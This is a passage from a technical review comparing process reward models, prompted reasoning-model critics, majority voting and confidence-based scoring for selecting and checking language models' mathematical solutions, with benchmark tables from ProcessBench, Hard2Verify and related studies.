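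The confusion did limited harm on easy problems. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgments on 160 steps from GSM8K and found 86% agreement when they used four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, probably because a wrong step then had more chances to lead to the right answer by luck. The labels were much worse when the model writing the continuations had not been trained on the questions.

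With 256 solutions per problem, the PRM nevertheless beat the vote for all three large executors tested. For DeepSeek-67B, the PRM scored 93.3% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for the vote and 92.6% for an ORM. On MATH-500, the PRM scored 47.0%, the vote 45.4% and the ORM 45.3%. As in the earlier experiments, having any trained critic produced most of the gain on the easy problems, while the step labels mattered more on the hard ones.

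### What went wrong with continuation labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team tried the same method on a larger scale and with a stronger executor. They started from about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions for each and eight continuations from every step. The executor, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then wrote eight solutions to each test problem. Majority voting averaged 66.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 65.5% for the better of the two PRMs trained on continuation labels and 64.9% for one trained on PRM800K.

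The team then compared sources of labels, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model prompted to judge each step. The last column gives results on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. F1 combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
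| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Prompted model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The critic that was worst at finding errors was the best at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N scoring, which counts only final answers. They checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found that a substantial share contained wrong steps, especially on harder problems. A critic that correctly rejects such a solution can get a lower score as a result. They also looked at where several public PRMs gave their lowest score. For four of them, it fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of the chosen solutions. These PRMs therefore worked much like ORMs, although they were nominally judging steps.

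So a good best-of-N result is weak evidence that a critic can find mistakes, which is what guided search and revision require.

To fix this, the team kept a solution only when the continuations and the prompted model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a critic trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the prompted model's labels. The team also advises treating a step as wrong only if all eight continuations fail. With these changes, their 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 67.6% on the same best-of-8 test and their 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.3%, both above the vote's 66.2%.

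Two other results from the paper weaken those numbers as evidence for step labels or for fine-tuning. An ORM of the larger size scored 68.9%, only 0.4 points below the PRM. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with no training as a critic, scored 67.6% when it compared the eight solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. That equals the small PRM's score, though QwQ is more than four times as large and had to write seven comparisons per problem. The fine-tuned critic's advantage here was that it needed less compute. Its training also relied on a prompted critic, which had filtered the labels.

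The two methods also performed about equally when the PRM guided the search. The large PRM chose among eight candidates for each next step and reached 66.6% with a general-purpose 7B executor. The large ORM chose among eight finished solutions and reached 66.5%.

### Cheaper labels

Since then, several groups have tried to make step labels easier to produce or less noisy. *SCAN* (2025) treats continuation labels as noisy data and tries to reduce both the noise and the computation needed to produce them.

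Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026), in *SPARE*, label steps without continuations. In one pass, a language model reads the executor's solution beside a reference solution, matches each step to the relevant parts of the reference, explains its judgment and gives a label. In the pencil problem, it would match the third step to "39 pencils left" in the reference and mark 49 as a numerical error. The method used 2.3 times fewer tokens than labelling by tree search, a more elaborate form of the continuation method, and matched it in quality. It needs a good worked solution for every training problem, whereas the continuation method needs only the answer.

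The accuracy gains in mathematics were small. With a Llama-3 8B executor and 20 solutions per problem, the vote scored 23.4% on MATH-500, and the new PRM used alone scored 20.9%. Weighting the vote by the PRM's scores raised accuracy to 24.1%, compared with 23.8% for an ORM used the same way. The gains were larger on two tasks outside mathematics. On questions that require combining several facts, the vote scored 19.7%, while best-of-20 scored 33.4% with an ORM and 34.9% with the PRM. On spatial reasoning, the corresponding figures were 25.4%, 41.7% and 43.7%. The PRM therefore beat the vote by about 15 and 18 points on these tasks, but the ORM, which was trained only on outcome labels, achieved most of that gain.

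Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, go further and use neither step labels nor known answers. They take a solution and a guess at where its first error is, put a plus sign after every step before that point and a minus sign after the suspect step, and read off the probability that an ordinary language model gives to each sign. For the pencil solution, the sequence plus, plus, minus ought to be more probable than four pluses. The score of a guess is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

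S(*j*) = log p(minus after step *j*) + Σ log p(plus after step *t*), for all *t* < *j*

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scores a batch of solutions in one prompt, so that earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A copy of the model is then trained as a PRM to pick the error positions with the highest joint score. This critic is fine-tuned, but its training signal comes entirely from the untrained model's judgments. It was better than the untrained model at finding first errors, by 8 to 13 points depending on the benchmark.

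The unsupervised PRM chose answers about as well as critics trained with labels. It averaged 60.1% over three benchmarks when choosing among eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Nine critics trained with labels of some kind scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including a control of identical design that learned from PRM800K's human labels and scored 60.0%. Perfect selection would have scored 69.1%. The scores may be close partly because Gadetsky and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of the last step alone. Zhang and colleagues had found that this method favours critics trained on continuations over those trained on human labels.

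*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) trains a generative critic to label each step and give a verdict on the whole solution, but rewards it only when the verdict is right. The step labels improve to the extent that the critic has to follow the steps to reach the right verdict. Uesato and colleagues had seen the same effect in their outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), without training for it.

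### What the gains depended on

The strength of the executor mattered most. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one PRM, trained on mathematics from a 72-billion-parameter model, to choose among programs written by different executors. Their results can be compared with those of Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who also kept a critic fixed while changing the executor. The coding scores are averages over four benchmarks.

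| Executor | Test | Majority vote | PRM's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 35.1% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-7B after reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 42.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Seven benchmarks | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Seven benchmarks | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Coding | 64.4% | 65.5% |

In each pair, the critic's advantage shrank or disappeared when the executor improved. The Mistral pair gives the clearest comparison because it uses the same model before and after further training. Combining the critic with the vote still helped the further-trained model, which then scored 43.5%. The unsupervised PRM also helped stronger executors less. It beat the vote by up to 6.9 points with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but larger executors gained less. The critic was fourteen times the size of that small Llama,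 so some of the gain may reflect the critic's own ability to solve the problems.

A larger critic can recover some of the lost accuracy. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen executor, a PRM of the same size scored 70.7%, half a percentage point above the vote. But Chen and colleagues trained PRMs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose quickly at first and then slowly, so each further gain requires a larger increase in model size.

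The effect of extra samples depended on how easily wrong solutions could get high scores from the critic. Cobbe and colleagues' small ORM improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, which they attributed to rare wrong solutions that it scored highly. The lead of Lightman and colleagues' PRM was still growing at 1,860 solutions, whereas their ORM got slightly worse on the easiest fifth of the problems as the number grew. On the three benchmarks that allow a comparison, the average for Zhang and colleagues' small PRM fell from 54.9% with 8 solutions to 53.7% with 64, while the vote's average rose from 52.7% to 53.2%, so the PRM's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.5.

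The critic also did better on problems and solutions like those in its training data. Lightman and colleagues had close to ideal conditions. PRM800K includes 4,500 problems from the test portion of MATH, though not the 500 used for testing, and the same executor wrote both the labelled solutions and the test solutions. When Wang and colleagues trained a critic on PRM800K and applied it to Llama executors, it did worse than the critic trained on their own automatic labels. They suggest this is because GPT-4's solutions differ from Llama's and because their own dataset was four times larger.

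Critics trained on one subject also worked fairly well on others. The PRM's lead in Lightman and colleagues' test carried over to physics and chemistry exams. In Chen and colleagues' coding test, the critic trained on mathematics did about as well as one trained on code, and with the 7B executor it did better than the code critic on three of four benchmarks. The way an executor writes its solutions may therefore matter more than their subject, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

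## Experiments on finding errors: trained critics against prompted reasoning models

Showing a critic a finished solution and asking where it first goes wrong tests error-finding more directly than best-of-N does. The strongest prompted models on this test are reasoning models, which have learned to work through a problem at length before answering. On the standard benchmark, they have outscored the critics trained on step labels.

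### The ProcessBench test

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced that benchmark in *ProcessBench*. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models: 400 to GSM8K problems, and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sets contain olympiad-level problems. The critic reads a problem and the numbered steps of a solution, then gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. It isn't scored on steps after the first error.

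Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics located the errors. Up to five annotators reviewed each solution, and three had to agree. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, so the test probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. The annotators had reference solutions, but the critics did not.

A wrong step appeared in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking only the final answer would have missed these errors.

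A critic's score combines two accuracies. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions where it names the right step, and *b* is the share of error-free solutions that it clears, then the score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, which learned from continuation labels, found the error in 18.0% of the 594 flawed MATH solutions and cleared 82.0% of the 406 error-free ones. Its F1 is 2 × 18.0 × 82.0 / (18.0 + 82.0), or 29.5. An ordinary average of the two rates would be 50, the same as for a critic that approves every solution, whose F1 is zero. The PRM's F1 was 47.9 on GSM8K, 24.8 on OlympiadBench and 23.8 on Omni-MATH, so its average over the four sets is 31.5.

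### Reasoning models as critics

*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used ProcessBench to compare trained PRMs with prompted models, including the open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

| Critic | Kind | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Trained PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Trained PRM | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
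| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Trained PRM | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Prompted general model | 65.6 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted general model | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Prompted small reasoning model | 60.8 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted reasoning model | 89.3 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted reasoning model | 90.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

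The large reasoning models beat Qwen's best PRM by at least five points, even though QwQ-32B is less than half its size. But prompting alone does not make a model a good critic. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size and family as QwQ-32B, scored 34 points lower. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen's PRM beat the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, by 20 points. A PRM of this kind also takes far less compute to run.

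To see where the ability to find errors comes from, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based reward and no step labels. During training, the model solved more problems and found more errors in other models' solutions. On GSM8K and MATH, its F1 for finding errors rose sharply in the first 80 training steps, while its accuracy at solving problems rose more gradually. Some of the early rise in F1 may only reflect the model learning to finish and format its answers, which would help with both tasks.

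They also checked whether models judge better on problems that they can solve. Their counts for all 3,400 cases give these rates:

| Prompted critic | Verdict right on problems it solves | Verdict right on problems it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 69.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.2% | 71.8% |

Solutions to hard problems tend to be harder to judge, so difficulty may account for part of each gap. Both reasoning models judged correctly about 70% of the time on problems they could not solve, so they cannot have relied entirely on comparing the solution with a correct answer of their own.

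When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own solution as a reference, its F1 rose from 45.1 to 58.8. (The paper prints 63.9, but the four scores behind that figure average 58.8.) Doing the same for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B slightly lowered their scores, perhaps because they already work through the problem while judging.

### Ranking answers from strong executors

A critic that finds errors in the work of open models from 2024 may still be of little use to a stronger model. Feng and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each write up to 64 solutions to each problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad. They then scored the steps of each solution with Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM and picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest.

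The PRM tied with majority voting in 17 of 24 comparisons, won 2 and lost 5, although the paper's abstract describes PRMs as underperforming here. The comparisons cover two executors, three contests and four sample sizes, and all six with 64 samples were ties. Each AIME has 30 problems and the CNMO set has 18, so most of the differences amount to a single problem. The PRM therefore added computation without a reliable gain.

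Feng and colleagues' Self-PRM method has the executor judge and rank its own solutions. It beat the vote in 13 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other 11. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B with 64 samples reached 80.0% using Self-PRM and 76.7% using the vote. The margins never exceeded two problems, and the same problems recur at every sample size, so the 13 wins are not independent. Self-PRM also needs a second piece of reasoning for every solution, and they did not compare the methods at equal compute. Extra samples might not have helped the vote much, though, because its accuracy did not change between 32 and 64 samples.

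On the hardest problems, self-ranking almost stopped working. For one CNMO problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, of which 2 were right, a precision of 3.6%. Picking a solution at random would have done slightly better, since 3 of the 64 were right. The pattern is similar when the hard problems in the paper's breakdown are added together:

| Model judging itself | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Share of approved solutions that were right |
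|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, 12 problems | 6 of 18 | 168 of 750 | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 problems | 37 of 107 | 165 of 789 | 18.3% |

Each model approved about a third of its correct solutions and just over a fifth of its wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1's precision was higher mainly because it had written more correct solutions. The approval rates therefore don't support Feng and colleagues' interpretation that its higher precision is a sign that stronger solvers judge themselves more reliably.

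### Training a critic to reason

The PRMs in these comparisons give a score without writing anything first, so the reasoning models had the advantage of being able to reason before they judged. Three other projects removed that advantage by training generative critics, which also reason in writing before they judge. All three critics were much better than the models they were trained from, but none beat a large reasoning model.

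Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used very little data for fine-tuning. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, and kept 1,000 written checks that matched the human labels on every step. These checks contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the number in PRM800K. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on them took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

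The resulting critic, ThinkPRM, scored 87.3 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and 85.7 on the Omni-MATH part. The same model with only a prompt scored 72.8 and 67.8. These F1 scores are for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which is easier than naming the wrong step, so they can't be compared with QwQ-32B's 83.7.

Part of the gain came from the critic giving usable verdicts more often. Before fine-tuning, 13% to 19% of the 14-billion-parameter model's judgments had no usable verdict, often because it repeated itself or ran out of space. Fine-tuning reduced this to about 2%. The model's scores before fine-tuning also rose, to 77.7 and 76.6, when Khalifa and colleagues asked it to look for the first bad step before giving its verdict. This cut ThinkPRM's lead to about nine points. The prompted baselines were small and mid-sized reasoning models and QwQ-32B-Preview. They did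 not include DeepSeek-R1, the final version of QwQ-32B or o1-mini.

ThinkPRM's advantage over conventional PRMs is clearer. The team trained a conventional PRM from the same 14-billion-parameter model on all of PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat it by 8% on a set of physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems, although both critics were trained only on mathematics.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, added code to the critic's analysis. For each step, their critic writes an analysis and a short Python program to check the step, runs the program, and then answers yes or no. They also changed how continuations become labels. GenPRM accepts a step only if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. In the pencil problem, the subtraction that gives 49 cuts the success rate from 0.75 to 0.25, a ratio of 0.33, so the step is labelled wrong. Hard labelling would mark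 it correct. Replacing hard labels with this rule raised F1 from 73.2 to 75.2.

Running code improved the scores only slightly. With eight judgments per step, the 7-billion-parameter critic scored 79.3 using written analysis alone and 80.5 when it also ran code. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 77.6 with one judgment and 82.6 with eight. GenPRM easily beat GPT-4o but not QwQ-32B, which is listed at 83.7 in the same table. QwQ-32B also generated the analyses used to train GenPRM, so the trained critics approached the performance of their source model but did not exceed it. The training can still be worthwhile, since the 7-billion-parameter version came within about three points of QwQ-32B, which is more than four times its size.

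*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained its critic mainly by reinforcement learning. The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 long critiques by a larger Qwen model. For each step of a solution, the larger model wrote one critique, then a second that checked the step in another way or looked for flaws in the first, and merged the two. The team then used reinforcement learning on labelled solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final judgment and 0 otherwise.

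The average F1 of Yang and colleagues' critic over six test sets, four of them from ProcessBench, rose from 34.1 to 54.1 after fine-tuning and to 67.1 after reinforcement learning. The best prompted model in the comparison, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 63.4. The gap narrowed when each critic took a majority vote over eight judgments, with the trained critic scoring 70.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 69.9. The trained critic also beat GPT-4o and a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Yang and colleagues did not test it against any large reasoning model. On ProcessBench alone, their critic averages about 66, below the 73.5 of Qwen's small PRM, which they did not include as a baseline.

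The revision test shows that it is hard to compare a critic that only criticises with one that can also solve the problem. DeepCritic's comments raised a 7-billion-parameter executor's accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.0% to 77.2%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's comments raised it to 80.0%, but that model often did not stop at the first error as instructed and went on to produce the correct answer, which the executor could copy.

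### Newer critics and harder tests

Trained critics have gained little on ProcessBench since then. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) built a critic that receives its own verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later ones. The later steps help because a reasoning model often explores a wrong idea and then abandons it, and a critic that reads only up to that point may count that idea as the first error. Showing the critic the later steps cut the share of wrongly located errors from 37.6% to 15.7%. In guided search, however, no later steps exist yet, so the executor must finish every candidate before the critic can score it.

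The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini, a model more than two years older, scored 87.9 in the same table. The table omits DeepSeek-R1, the finished QwQ-32B and every later reasoning model. On PRMBench, another test of step errors, the trained critic beat the best prompted model, an early Gemini reasoning model, by 74.6 to 70.3. However, PRMBench uses artificial errors planted in correct solutions, and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues had trained their critic partly on planted errors, so the test resembles the critic's training data.

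*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses stronger executors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. Most of the problems are open-ended and ask for a proof or an argument, so the critic cannot just compare final answers. A step also fails if the solution does not justify it well enough. Both trained and prompted critics scored much lower at finding the first error than they did on ProcessBench.

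| Critic | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 83.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored highest at 69.7, followed by the open model gpt-oss-120B at 60.6. Prompted models differed from one another much more than DeepSeek-R1 differed from the trained PRMs. Qwen's large PRM beat several prompted models, including GPT-4.1 at 21.3, and nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4 at 39.3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to trained critics because Pandit and colleagues did not include ThinkPRM, GenPRM or DeepCritic. The PRMs they did include learned mostly from problems with short final answers.

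The weak critics failed by approving nearly everything. Reasoning at its highest setting instead of its lowest raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 for marking individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Voting over up to sixteen quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B did not help, as the theory predicts when a critic misses the same errors each time. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models solve much harder problems, so they should score higher if judging continues to improve along with solving.

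Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends step-level testing to logic and science, and marks the type of each error and the reason for it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested their critic on records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. It located the earliest error 54% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt and 45% for GPT-4.1 inside a purpose-built debugging system. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so this result doesn't show how well the best prompted critics would do.

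### Doing without step labels and doing without training

The ProcessBench scores support the conclusion that a large model that has learned to solve problems well can find errors without further training in judging. They don't show that critics need no training at all, because the prompted models that did well had been trained extensively on solving problems, with rewards for right answers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score of 49.3 is a better indication of what a prompt achieves without that training. A developer who already has a large model that solves problems well can use it as a critic and pay only to run it. There is still good reason to train a critic if it has to be small, as the gains of GenPRM and DeepCritic over their starting models show.

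Training a large model to find errors does not require step labels. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B learned to find errors from rewards for final answers. The unsupervised PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained also beat its own base model without labels.

For smaller critics, step labels still seem to help. Khalifa and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM on written checks filtered only by whether the final verdict was right. It was much worse at guiding search than a version trained on checks that matched the human step labels, even though it had almost twice as many examples. DeepCritic scored 67.1 with human labels and 63.5 with automatic ones, although it had nearly three times as many human-labelled examples as automatically labelled ones. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), a PRM trained in a new way beat Qwen's PRM on the MATH part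 of ProcessBench, but Qwen's, with its large supply of step labels, remained the best overall.

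## Experiments with untrained scoring: votes, confidence and a larger model's probabilities

Votes and probability scores take less compute than a prompted reasoning model's long written judgments, because votes need only the executor's answers and probability scores need only the token probabilities that a language model computes anyway. On finished solutions, probability scores usually add little to a majority vote. They work better while the executor is still writing, and one such method has performed as well as search guided by a trained PRM.

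### What voting adds

Voting gave early language models large gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, whose score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with a vote over 40 answers. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting also raised Qwen3-8B, a newer, small reasoning model, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a hard contest, but this took 512 solutions per problem.

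A model that is nearly always right gains little from sampling more answers. Loo (*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one answer per question and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped improving at around 10 answers and got slightly worse beyond 15. That test had only 250 questions, so the decline may be noise. Loo also had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

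On very hard questions, voting can reinforce a mistake. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time, a vote over 64 answers is right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this effect on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, a vote over 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered it on 56.6% of the individual questions. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3% but fell on 65.7% of questions. These shares are close to the shares of questions that the vote gets wrong (63% and 69%), because a wrong vote lowers accuracy on any question that a single answer would sometimes get right.

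Voting only on the right questions would therefore save compute and improve accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Using the answer key to decide when to vote gave better accuracy than always voting, with 23% to 30% of the compute. Without an answer key, the decision is much harder. Bahuguna tried voting only when the first few answers disagreed, or when the model's token probabilities were spread out, and neither rule beat always voting. Even when at least three quarters of Qwen's answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

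### The executor's own confidence

A model is confident about its next token when nearly all the probability falls on one option in its vocabulary, the full set of tokens it can write. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, turn this into a score for a whole solution:

Self-certainty = −(1/(*nV*)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log( *V* · p(*j* | text before token *i*) )

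Here *n* is the number of tokens in the solution, *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and *j* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The score is zero if all tokens are equally likely, and it rises as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

A simpler measure is the average log-probability of the tokens the model picked. Kang and colleagues found that this average tended to favour long solutions and broken ones that repeated themselves and never reached an answer. Self-certainty largely avoided both problems.

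It still chose answers less well than a vote did. With 64 solutions per MATH problem from Llama-3.1-8B, the most self-certain solution was right 56.7% of the time and the vote 63.4%. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two. They rank the *N* solutions by self-certainty and give the solution at rank *r* this many votes:

v(*r*) = (*N* − *r* + 1)^*p*

When *p* is 0, this is an ordinary majority vote, and as *p* grows, the top-ranked solution decides the result. Suppose five solutions to the pencil problem, ranked from most to least self-certain, give the answers 78, 78, 98, 98 and 98. An ordinary vote returns 98. With *p* = 1, the solutions cast 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 78 wins by 9 to 6. On MATH, the best setting of *p* reached 64.1%, only 0.7 points above the ordinary vote, and Kang and colleagues found that setting by trying several values on the test problems. Self-certainty is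 more useful for writing programs, where every answer is different and a majority vote can't work. Picking the most self-certain of several programs beat writing just one.

Averaging confidence over a whole solution can hide an uncertain passage, so Fu and colleagues measure it over stretches of about 2,000 tokens. They score each solution by its least confident stretches or by its ending, discard low-scoring solutions, and take a weighted vote over the rest. These are their results with 512 solutions per problem. For the last column, they kept only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings. HMMT is a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

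| Executor and contest | One answer | Majority vote | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The gains are sometimes large, but the last row shows a loss, which Fu and colleagues attribute to confident wrong solutions. Keeping 90% of solutions instead of 10% avoided that loss but removed most of the gains. Another version of the method stops generating a solution as soon as its confidence drops too low. It cut token use by up to 84.7% compared with a vote over 512 full solutions, with similar or better accuracy in most tests. Some of that saving came from stopping once one answer had 95% of the vote, which an ordinary vote could also do.

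The gains did not carry over to a smaller test. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) applied the same scores to 128 solutions per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Keeping only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it fell from 81.7% to 74.7%. They point out that this left only about 13 votes per question, compared with 51 in the original experiment. Keeping 90% changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. They also trained a small network on solutions labeled right or wrong, giving it only the sequence of confidence values. It beat the vote by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

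Confidence may help so little because it separates easy questions from hard ones better than it separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured the odds Qwen2.5-7B gave its chosen option letter over the next most likely one. Across all questions, these odds exceeded about 22,000 to 1 for 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones. They did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers to the same question. Even answers that disagreed with the majority typically had odds of several hundred million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning fixes the answer before the model writes the letter.

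Training can improve how well a model's confidence ranks its answers to the same question. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting votes by confidence added 0.4 points on average for a model trained with ordinary GRPO and 1.5 points for one whose training also rewarded higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Using the probabilities during writing

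If the reasoning determines the answer early, the probabilities may be more useful before that point. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the executor's own probabilities to revise a solution as it develops. Its method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete solution with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is the solution's ordinary probability and α is greater than 1, so likely solutions become even more likely.

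Power sampling differs from making the model favour likelier tokens because it favours openings that lead to at least one very likely solution. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. The second opening is more likely overall, by 0.6 to 0.4, and squaring those two numbers increases its relative lead. Squaring the probability of each complete solution instead gives 0.16 for the first opening and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, so power sampling favours the first.

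No one can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The executor writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, and rewrites from there. A formula based on the two versions' probabilities determines which to keep, and the process repeats before the next block. On MATH-500, models of up to 7 billion parameters came close to the accuracy of their GRPO-trained versions without any training or critic, and they did better than those versions on programming problems.

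Going back to random points wastes computation because most tokens are nearly certain. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that uncertain tokens are rare and come in clusters. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, 56.7% of blocks contained no token uncertain enough to revisit. Their version of the method skips those blocks and restarts just before an uncertain token in the others. It ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original method, with the best or joint-best accuracy in 5 of 9 tests. Letting rewrites extend into earlier blocks worked better for mathematics and science, while rewriting only the current block worked better for code.

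*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and also matches or beats GRPO. Both papers draw on evidence that reinforcement learning mainly shifts probability towards solutions the model already favoured. Power sampling does the same, so these methods may add less to a model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Scoring chunks with a larger model

A larger model's probabilities could catch mistakes that the executor makes with confidence, but they are a weak guide to whether a finished solution is correct. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read an executor's answer and measured how improbable its tokens were under that model. The chance that a wrong answer looked more improbable than a right one was 0.75 on MMLU but only 0.62 for the worked solutions of GSM8K (0.5 is no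 better than guessing). When the second model wrote its own answer and they checked whether it agreed with the executor's, the figure for GSM8K was 0.90.

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, use a larger model's probabilities earlier, while the executor is writing. In their method, Chunk-Level Guided Generation, the small model proposes *k* possible continuations, each exactly *L* tokens long. The large model reads them all and computes the average log-probability of each chunk *c*, given the text so far, *h*:

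ℓ(*c*) = (1/*L*) · Σⱼ log π(*c*ⱼ | *h*, earlier tokens of *c*)

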